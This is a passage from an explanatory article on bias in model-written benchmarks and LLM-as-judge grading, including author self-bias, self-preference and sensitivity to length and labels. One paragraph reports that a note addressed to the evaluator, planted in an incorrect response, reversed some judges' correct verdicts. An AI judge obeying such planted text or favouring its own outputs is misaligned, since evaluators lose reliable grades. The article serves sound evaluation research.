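They attribute 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to errors in the answer keys. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three separate effects, which exceeds the self-bias of the whole test by a third in mathematics and almost a fifth in language understanding. The effects must overlap, so the exact percentages mean little. The evidence that the keys contribute most is much stronger, because the key alone produced nearly as much self-bias as the whole test.

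The estimate for subject matter is the least reliable of the three. To isolate this effect, people should have reworded the author model's questions and written new answers, but that would have been too much work for so many tests, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. If o3-mini shares some of the author models' mistakes, the estimate for subject matter may include part of the effect of wrong answer keys. The estimate for the answer key is more reliable because it uses the original questions and human answers from MATH and MMLU-Pro.

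### Pooling several author models

The repair that Yuan and colleagues propose, also called Silencer, needs several author models and has four steps:

1. **Shared topics.** Each model lists features that questions could have, such as a topic or a number of reasoning steps. Each then merges everyone's lists into one and writes its questions from the merged list.
2. **Cross-paraphrasing.** A model chosen at random from the group rewords each question without changing its meaning.
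3. **Key calibration.** All the models answer each question. The original author reads their answers and reasoning, and then decides on the final key.
4. **Weighted ensemble.** The final test draws questions from every author, with more from the authors whose tests appear less biased.

The weights in the last step come from a loop. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's average score over all the tests. It then checks how well the scores on each author's test correlate with these averages:

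new weight of test i ∝ max(0, correlation of test i with the weighted average) + 0.000001

The loop recalculates the averages with the new weights and repeats until the weights stop changing. An author whose test ranks the models very differently from the other authors' tests therefore contributes fewer questions. In early experiments, weights based on this correlation tracked the true self-bias better than weights based on each author's estimated self-bias or accuracy.

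The table shows results for tests generated with BenchMaker. The correlation is between models' scores on the generated test and their scores on the human-written benchmark.

| Version of the test | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author, no repair | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With the first three steps | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
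| Also pooled, equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Also pooled, calculated weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Over three subjects and two methods of generating questions, the full repair raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the reduction in self-bias came from simply pooling the author models. This is unsurprising, since each author writes only part of the test and the others have the same kind of advantage on their own parts. The number of authors varied at random between three and seven across runs, and larger groups did better. With equal weights, self-bias was 0.031 for three authors and 0.008 for all seven. Calculated weights barely reduced self-bias for three authors (to 0.030), so an evaluator with only a few author models can reasonably use equal weights.

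Pooling does little to help a tested model that wrote none of the questions, because that model never gets the advantage authors have on their own questions. Pooling also cannot remove mistakes that all the authors share. The weights could even worsen mistakes that most authors share. If six authors have the same false belief and the seventh does not, the seventh's test will tend to disagree with the average and lose weight.

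Many answer keys were also still wrong after the repair. With o3-mini again used in place of a human checker, the measured share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2% after key calibration. A model with perfect knowledge would therefore still score about 89%. The repair makes the ranking fairer, but the scores remain too unreliable to test whether a model meets a fixed standard. The repaired method uses about 30% more tokens than the unrepaired one, which is cheap compared with paying experts.

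### Translation tests that models wrote and graded

If a model does well on its own translation test, wrong answer keys cannot be the whole explanation, because a translation has no single correct version. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich studied such tests in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every translation direction. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. The main experiment covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from.

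For each text, Xu and colleagues turned the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best. Ties were common, so all the averages are below 2.

| Translator | Rank when Gemini wrote and graded | Rank when GPT wrote and graded | Rank when Claude wrote and graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model put itself first. The clearest case is Claude, which the other two both put last. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as

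bias of model i = rank that i gives itself − average rank that the other models give i

A negative result means that a model favors itself. Gemini's bias was 1.22 − (1.51 + 1.46)/2, or about −0.26. GPT's was −0.29 and Claude's −0.55. In the individual languages, every model favored itself except Gemini in Kurdish, where its bias was nearly zero.

The formula uses no human judgments, and it probably overstates how far each model raises its own rank. Suppose three equally good models each move themselves up by 0.2 places. If there are no ties, each must also move the other two down by 0.1. The gap between the rank a model gives itself and the rank its rivals give it is then 0.3, although it raised itself by only 0.2. This effect doesn't account for all of the self-bias, but with only two other models to compare against, the figures don't reliably measure its size.

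Xu and colleagues then measured the effects of writing and grading separately. For writing, they kept the models' texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a neural network built to estimate translation quality. For grading, they used texts written by people.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
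| Graded translations of human texts only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |

All three models showed significantly more self-bias when they both wrote the texts and graded than when they only wrote the texts. GPT showed most of its combined bias when it only wrote the texts, while most of Claude's appeared only when it also graded. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of bias compound. This seems right for Claude, but Gemini and GPT were at least as biased when they graded human texts as when they did both jobs. This comparison is rough because the human texts were different, but it suggests that self-preference in grading is a large part of the problem.

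An evaluator can also accidentally make a test easier for the model that wrote it. When the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, the texts were easier for them to translate. In Bemba, Gemini's error score on MetricX-QE was 2.7 for texts it wrote with a translation and 8.5 for texts it wrote without one. However, having the models write only the text did not remove the self-bias.

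### Rare languages and repetitive texts

The bias in writing probably arises because models write with little variety in languages they know poorly. A model's texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled the other models' texts. In one Aymara text about cell phones, Gemini repeated the same word dozens of times, then translated the passage into a normal English sentence. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's had such heavy repetition, but none of Claude's did.

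From English into Bemba or Aymara, every model's bias was between −0.15 and 0.15. From Bemba into English, the bias was −0.59 for Gemini, −0.20 for GPT and −0.62 for Claude. All three models write varied English, so their English texts have fewer peculiarities that could help the model that wrote them.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended prompts like those on Chatbot Arena. Gemini's bias was close to zero in English and −0.39 in Bemba. GPT's bias was about −0.21 in both English and Korean and −0.22 in Bemba, although they describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero in general. Using a common language is a sensible precaution, but it will not prevent bias in every model.

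Measured bias can also be low because the test is too easy to reveal it. In Chinese-to-English translation, all the average grades were between 5.5 and 6 out of 6, though each model still gave itself the highest grade by a very small margin.

To reduce the bias, Xu and colleagues filtered the texts for diversity, keeping the 50 of every 200 that were least similar to the same model's other texts, as measured by shared sequences of characters. Using these instead of a random 50 reduced the bias from writing alone from −0.21 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.24 to −0.20 for GPT, and moved Claude's from −0.05 to slightly above zero. When the models also graded, the filter still reduced Gemini's bias (from −0.34 to −0.25) but had almost no effect on GPT's or Claude's. The filter requires four times as many texts as the test will use, so it is worth trying mainly when something other than the model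 that wrote the texts does the grading.

The models were more reliable when they tested weaker models. All three ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third at translating Bemba, with gaps of about half a place or more between neighbors. The three models that wrote the questions were not in this comparison, so they could not inflate their own scores. An evaluator can probably trust a model-written test to separate models that differ this much, but not to decide between the model that wrote it and a close rival.

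### Rewriting existing questions

Having a model reword an existing benchmark seems safer than having it write a new one, because the answer key can still come from people, but the rewording may change a question so that the original answer is no longer correct. *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, Hikvision Research Institute, 2025) tested for this problem. Four models, Mistral Large, Yi-1.5-34B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, reworded questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. All four then rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence that the original answer was still correct.

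The over-confidence measure counts questions where the model that did the rewording still accepts the answer, with a rating above 6, while the others all reject it, with ratings below 5. Each such question contributes

rewording model's rating × (10 − average rating of the others)

If the model that reworded the question gives a 9 and the others average 2, the question adds 9 × 8 = 72. Every other question adds zero, and the final figure is the average over all questions.

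As the share of reworded questions rose from none to all, over-confidence increased, most clearly for Llama and Yi. The opposite case, in which only the rewording model rejected the answer, stayed about as rare. This suggests that a model often fails to detect when its own rewording has spoiled a question. But the probe measured confidence in the answer key, not test scores, so it doesn't show how many points the rewording model would gain.

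In MMLU subjects where the four models scored poorly, they more often agreed that a question's answer no longer fit, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.47. A reworded benchmark may therefore make models look worse in their weak subjects than they are.

Agreement among models does not prove that an answer is right. If three models reject the original answer, they may have found a spoiled question, or they may all have made the same mistake while the fourth was right. Models train on much of the same text, so their votes are not independent, and adding more models may not make the verdict more accurate. The translation study has the same weakness, since the two other models may favor the same style. Someone has to check a sample of the questions against a source other than the models to determine which answers are right.

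Chen, Tian and colleagues also derive a useful formula for what rewriting does to bias. Let ε be the bias of the original benchmark and Δ the change that the rewriting brings, so that the new bias is ε + Δ. The average squared bias is then

E[(ε + Δ)²] = E[ε²] + 2Cov(ε, Δ) + (2E[ε]E[Δ] + E[Δ²])

The three parts are called the original, related and independent terms. The related term is negative when the rewriting lowers the scores of the models that the old benchmark overrated. The independent term depends on the average size of the change in scores, whichever models it affects.

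If one of two tested models has memorized part of the benchmark and scores 8 points too high, while the other's score is accurate, the average squared bias is (8² + 0²)/2 = 32. If rewriting the questions lowers the first model's score by 6 points and leaves the second's unchanged, the related term is −24 and the independent term is −6, so the average squared bias falls to 2. But if the first model does the rewriting and its score rises by another 4 points as a result, the terms are +16 and +24, and the average squared bias rises to 72.

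The formula is an identity, so it doesn't establish how large these effects are in practice. But it shows that a rewrite meant to remove contamination can make the test worse if it benefits the model that had memorized the original. Chen, Tian and colleagues prefer to alter the questions by fixed rules, so there is no author model for the questions to favor.

### Checked questions and newer models

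If wrong answer keys cause most author self-bias, careful checking should remove most of it. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, supports this. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 tasks. The researchers ran the code, removed near-copies of public benchmarks and had two people review each task, which left 1,800 of the 2,052. After allowing for differences in model, language and type of task, models had no significant advantage on tasks written by a model from their own family. Model rankings on the three sets of tasks also agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.91.

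*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six to eight models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Programs and a judge model removed about 11% of the 16,669 questions as faulty. The rejection rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next, and a model's skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with its skill at writing them. On the remaining English computer science questions, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family than on the rest, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on questions from its own family.

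These gaps partly reflect how difficult the questions were. On the questions that a program could grade, the whole panel averaged about 3 points lower on Claude's questions than on the other authors', which accounts for perhaps a third of Claude's gap. The rest is still evidence against an advantage for Claude. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) also reports almost no family advantage in a test where models look for the sentence that does not belong in a text. But its measure subtracts the other families' average accuracy from the author family's, so a weak family that matched the others only on its own test would also appear unbiased.

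*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on the other side. It tests how well models judge conversations. An author model writes two conversations about the same document and puts one flaw into one of them. The tested model has to pick the better conversation, find the turn with the flaw and name the type of flaw. The answer is fixed before the author model writes anything, and a separate check removes pairs where the flaw did not come out as planned.

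GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in the published version and came second among 21 models. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was first both times. The second set had only 107 usable pairs, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but each of the two models ranked higher on the conversations it wrote, which is consistent with author self-bias. Wrong answer keys are a less likely cause here than in mathematics. A model may find it easier to spot the kind of flaw it would write itself, and checking the answers would not remove that advantage.

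Studies of search systems also disagree. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found little or no advantage for systems built on the model that wrote the queries, although the model-written queries were easier for every system. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's queries and relevance labels favored systems based on GPT. This bias distorted absolute scores more than comparisons between systems. The test collection had only 31 model-written queries, 18 of them by GPT-4, which is too few to settle the disagreement.

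The reliability of model-written questions also depends on what the evaluator wants to compare. Many chatbots retrieve documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found that model-written questions produced much the same ranking of retrieval settings as human-written ones, but did not produce a reliable ranking of the language models that wrote the answers. They suggest that the questions' style may favor some of those models. Retrieval settings are less likely to benefit because they have no writing style.

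One way to limit the advantage is to give the question-writing model less to decide. In *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, and the right and wrong answers come from existing annotations of the video. Gemini is also one of the tested models. This design removes the main cause of answer keys that repeat the question writer's own errors, but it works only where reliable annotations already exist.

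The safest choice is to leave the model that wrote the questions out of the ranking. Tang and colleagues compared rankings from two question sets, each written by a different model, and the correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.98 when they dropped the two models that wrote them. If the model has to stay in, a second set written by another model can show whether writing the test affected its rank. This set can be fairly small, since Tang and colleagues generated only 150 pairs for theirs, compared with 1,200 for the original.

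## Having a strong model grade the answers

Evaluators usually choose one of the strongest available models as the judge because they assume that a more capable model grades more accurately and fairly. There is good evidence that it grades more accurately, at least on questions with a definite answer, but much weaker evidence that it grades more fairly. Some very capable judges favor their own responses, others mark their own down, and most are influenced by features unrelated to correctness, such as length.

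### Why grading can require solving

A judge with a reliable answer key mostly has to compare the response with the key, but without one it has to work out whether the response is right. This is sometimes much easier than answering the question. For example, checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is easier than finding those two factors. Many test questions can't be checked this quickly. If a response gives the capacity of a noisy communication channel as 0.79 bits, the judge has to calculate the capacity or follow the derivation closely enough to find any mistake.

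In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges tell correct responses from incorrect ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, using questions from MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench whose answers a program can check. They kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each of the 350 test items pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. Because GPT-4o wrote both, the judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

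Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders. It was marked right if it picked the correct response both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so a judge that always picked the first response would score zero. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, 80.9%. When o3-mini was set to reason less, its score fell to 70.6%.

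Tan and colleagues also had four of the judges answer the questions themselves. Overall, judging accuracy was close to solving accuracy, but the two differed a lot by subject.

| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all questions | Solving, code | Judging, code | Solving, mathematics | Judging, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
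| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 37.5% | 64.3% |

Spotting mistakes was apparently easier than avoiding them in mathematics, but harder in code. The overall figures also suggest that wrong responses misled the judges. If GPT-4o had judged correctly whenever it could solve the question, and guessed separately for each order of the responses on the rest, it would have scored about 66% (54.6% plus a quarter of the remaining 45.4%). It scored about 9 points less.

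### Recent judges and harder questions

The best judges now get nearly all of these pairs right. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with extended reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. Subramanian averaged the results of the two orders instead of counting contradictory verdicts as wrong, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the original ones. The pairs have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

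Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss. An evaluator should not expect 95% accuracy on a new test, though, because these questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. A dynamic evaluation that stays hard for the tested models will also include questions that are hard for the judge.

Subramanian's other experiments support the idea that solving the question is the main difficulty. He tested 14 "decision models," cheap models that return a probability for each option without writing out reasoning. On their own, they judged 66.6% to 84.6% of JudgeBench pairs correctly. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a short reference answer to each question, 11 of the 14 reached 90.3% to 93.4%. A cheap judge can do nearly as well as an expensive one if another model has already solved the question.

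Grading against a reference answer can save a lot of money. Picking the best of 16 responses cost about half a cent per question with one reference answer and 16 calls to Jev, one of the decision models, compared with 8.3 cents using GPT-5.6 with reasoning. However, a wrong reference can distort the grades of all 16 responses, and if GPT-5.6 also takes the test, its reference answers bring back author self-bias.

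Reference answers don't help with every kind of question. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, they lowered the accuracy of the two strongest decision models from about 87% to 82% and 79%, probably because checking the final answer misses other differences in quality.

Judges of different strength may also do about equally badly. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter model up to frontier models, grade plans for using software tools. Each plan had to call the right tools in the right order with the right inputs. A program scored the same plans against a verified reference plan. On hard requests, when the judges could not see the reference, each judge's agreement with the program was between 77% and 82%. Agreement is one minus the average gap between the two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

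Some of this disagreement may come from how the program scores plans. Verma and colleagues made the requests harder by making them vaguer but kept the same reference plan, so a judge could reasonably accept a plan that the program marked down. But people who checked 120 of the hard cases agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, so the judges probably made mistakes too. Showing GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference plan slightly lowered their agreement with the program, perhaps because they followed the plan too literally.

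### An advantage without self-preference

A judge that also takes the test can gain an unfair advantage even if it treats all responses alike, because the questions it cannot grade reliably are largely the ones it got wrong.

Suppose the judge and a rival each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The judge grades perfectly on the 80 questions it can solve, but on the other 20 it accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. All 20 of its own mistakes are on those 20 questions, so it accepts 10 of them and gives itself 90 points. The rival made 10 of its mistakes on questions the judge can solve, and the judge rejects all 10. The rival therefore gets 70 points on those 80 questions and 10 on the other 20, for a total of 80, which is 10 points below the judge even though both answered the same number correctly.

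JudgeBench provides some evidence of this problem. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Claude's drop is partly due to the choice of questions, since the second set contains only those that Claude answered inconsistently. But a judge in a real evaluation also has to grade its own responses to questions it finds difficult.

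### Self-preference and real quality

A judge that chooses its own responses 70% of the time may be biased, or its responses may be better that often. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these explanations with mathematics, multiple-choice and coding questions that had checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own responses with those of seven other models. Models that solved more questions were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

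When strong judges chose their own responses, they were usually correct. On mathematics questions where exactly one of two responses was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own response was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's response is rarely the wrong one of the two. If its response is right on 96 of 100 such questions and it always chooses those, then choosing its own response on 86% of the other four adds only three or four mistakes.

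A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, so self-preference may not explain the 86%. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong response with another model's wrong response to the same question and checked how often the judge chose the replacement. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

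On a set of general instructions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior responses 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior responses. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong responses to reading-comprehension questions 33.5% of the time, but 7.6 percentage points less often than it chose other models' wrong responses. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across their experiments to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

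This is a strong reason to distrust simple counts of how often a judge chooses its own responses. The comparison is imperfect because some wrong responses are more convincing than others, and more plausible mistakes from the other model can hide some real self-preference. Most of the tested models are also small or old by current standards.

### Comparing responses of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used a different method that also works for questions without a single correct answer. Twenty models each responded to 100 general requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Yang and colleagues treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by no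 more than 0.25 points.

Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own response, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted a choice only if the model picked the same response both times, which prevents a preference for the first or second position from counting as self-preference. They also gave it pairs of equally good responses from two other models, with one of the two marked in advance as the "target." The bias is

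β = share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own response − share of third-party pairs in which it chooses the target

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4% of third-party pairs. Its bias was therefore 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, the highest of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, which means it was biased against its own responses. The bias was statistically significant in 17 models, of which eight favored their own responses and nine disfavored them.

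Yang and colleagues also checked whether the judges could recognize clear differences in quality. The last column below shows how often each judge chose the better response when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | Chose its own response | Chose the third-party target | Bias | Correct on clear differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
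| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.499 | 0.399 | +0.100 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

These judges were about equally good at recognizing clear differences, but their biases varied widely. A judge with low bias can still be unreliable. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.001, but it almost never picked the same response in both orders and was right on only 51% of the clear differences. Of the 13 models that were right at least 80% of the time, only three had a bias within 0.08 of zero.

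The subtraction removes less of a judge's general taste in style and length than Yang and colleagues intend. Their definition counts each third-party pair twice, once with each response as the target, so the target's share is about half the share of pairs in which the judge chooses consistently. A judge that likes long, heavily formatted responses and also writes them will choose its own more often, and the subtraction does not correct for this. The measured bias therefore combines a preference for the judge's own responses with a preference for its style of writing. In a ranking, the preference for style would also help other models that write similarly.

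The quality scores are another weak point. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.658 and differed by 0.54 points on average for the same response, more than twice the largest difference the study treats as equal. In a check of 1,000 responses, most of them deliberately close in quality, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the decisions about which pairs were equal. The study also used only 100 prompts and did not separate self-preference from a preference for models of the same family. Its tables by type of task contradict each other, so only the overall results are usable. For text generation, one table gives Qwen3-235B-Thinking a bias of 0.86 and another gives 0.336.

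The method's main advantage is its low cost. Scoring the 2,000 responses cost $77.81, while Yang and colleagues estimate that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. An evaluator could afford to check every candidate judge this way, although human scores on a sample would make the results more reliable.

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by asking the judge which response was better on each of the five qualities separately and taking the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favored themselves. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was under 20%.

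### Telling the judge who wrote a response

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed all differences in writing style. They had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

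Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. GPT-5.5's gap was 0.86 points. But other judges also tended to give high scores to the selections of the models that scored themselves highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose judges compared full responses, in which style could still make a difference.

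Chae and colleagues then described each selection to the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model." Half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labeled as another model's.

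When the experiment was repeated with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores. Neither task had correct answers, so the effect may be smaller when a judge can check the response. Still, hiding the author takes little effort, and evaluators should do it routinely. They should also remove phrases in which a model names itself.

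### Length, formatting and other irrelevant features

Judges are also influenced by features unrelated to who wrote the response. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which tests for 12 such biases. It takes pairs of responses for which people have already chosen the better one and changes something that should not affect the verdict.

For seven of the biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites the two responses so that only the worse one has the tempting feature. These features are length, citations of authorities, attractive formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, positive emotion and specific detail. Two other tests change the text around the responses. One adds a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse response, and the other puts "wait, wait, wait" before the second response, as if it were a correction. The remaining tests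 swap the order of the responses or add a statement of the writer's gender or race to the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro removes pairs in which a rewrite or an added statement has changed which response is better.

The measure is the share of correct verdicts that the change makes wrong:

bias sensitivity = verdicts that were correct before and wrong after / all verdicts that were correct before

This separates bias from lack of knowledge, because a judge that already chose the wrong response does not count as biased. GPT-3.5-Turbo had an overall sensitivity of 35.2%. Three stronger judges did much better, but each had particular weaknesses.

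| Changed feature | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% |
| Citation of authorities | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Formatting | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 19.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Order | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Statement of gender | 10.3% | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| Statement of race | 12.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% |
| All 12 biases | 10.2% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

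Before the changes, all three judges were correct on 83% to 84% of the pairs, so accuracy would not have shown that o4-mini was nearly three times as sensitive to length as Claude. An evaluator should test a judge's sensitivity to the features that vary most among the tested models' responses.

The measure overstates the total harm because it ignores verdicts that the change makes right. Of Claude's 4,504 verdicts, 384 went from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points for o4-mini and over 21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Many of the strong judges' changed verdicts may be unstable decisions about close pairs.

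Newer judges seem to resist at least the crudest manipulation. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the incorrect response, it reversed only 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts and 1.1% of those of GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Among the decision models, the share reversed ranged from zero to 49%. Length remains a problem, since GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy on another benchmark when the worse response was more elaborate.

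### Using the same judge in every round

Using one judge for every round makes the scores easier to compare, but it also repeats the judge's biases. How those biases affect the ranking depends on which models they favor.

| Bias | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Equal strictness toward all models | Scores shift, but the order stays the same |
| Preference for one position | Mostly cancels out if the judge sees each pair in both orders; otherwise it helps whichever model usually has that position |
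| Preference for length or formatting | The same models gain in every round, and a developer can move up by changing a model's style |
| Self-preference | The judge's own model ranks too high, or too low if the bias is negative |
| Reaction to author labels | Models gain or lose according to the label, unless the evaluator hides it |

A judge can also be stricter with one model than with another for no obvious reason. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests from scientists, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash 4.80. The two other judges gave them, on average, 8.11 and 6.36. There is no sign here that GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its own score, but its lead over Gemini was 3.10 points by its own grading and 1.75 by the others'. The other judges may have been too generous to Gemini, but an evaluator with only one judge would not notice the disagreement.

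Similar differences appear when the correct answers are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that Mistral Large, when grading biology answers, accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3 12B's. It also accepted 60.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65.2% of Gemma's. If both models really answered 70% of the questions correctly, their measured scores would be

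Qwen: 0.70 × 0.988 + 0.30 × 0.605 = 87.3%

Gemma: 0.70 × 0.746 + 0.30 × 0.652 = 71.8%

The judge would put Qwen more than 15 points ahead of an equally good model. Evaluators would not see this in the judge's average accuracy over both models, so they should check its errors separately for each tested model.

Strictness also matters more when a response must meet several requirements to pass. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of met requirements, a response that meets all ten of a question's independent requirements passes only 74% of the time. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses this kind of grading, so it chose GPT-5.4 as its judge over Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini agreed slightly more with the experts (a kappa of 0.726 against 0.715). GPT-5.4's errors were more evenly balanced between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, while the Gemini and Claude judges made more than three wrong rejections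 for each wrong acceptance.

The same benchmark reports that judges were not lenient toward models from their own company, because each judge agreed least with the experts on those models. This is weak evidence by itself, since a judge that was too lenient toward those models would also disagree with the experts.

More rounds reduce random error but not bias, so they can make a wrong ranking look more convincing. If model A is really 1 point better than model B, but the judge's formatting bias gives B an extra 4 points, B leads by 3 points on average. With a random error of 3 points per round, that lead looks inconclusive after one round but well established after nine, when the error of the average has fallen to 1 point.

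Replacing the judge may remove such a bias, but it also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, because a change could come from the tested models or from the new judge. To tell which, the evaluator has to keep the old responses and have the new judge grade a sample of them.

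## Changing the judge's instructions or using several judges

An evaluator can try to reduce a judge's bias without paying for new human labels. The cheapest way is to change the prompt, which adds only a few words to each call. Showing each pair of responses in both orders doubles the number of calls, and asking the judge to criticize its own verdict also adds calls. Using a panel can multiply the cost by the number of judges. These methods can reduce biases that change with the prompt, the order or the judge, but not an error that every judge makes.

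### Better prompts and reversed order

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for judging pairs of responses. The baseline was a plain prompt. The others were a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, judging each pair in both orders, a majority vote over three calls to the same judge, a panel of judges from different companies, a reference answer, and two combinations. The cheaper combination asks for the rubric scores and the reasoning in one prompt and runs it with the responses in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie.

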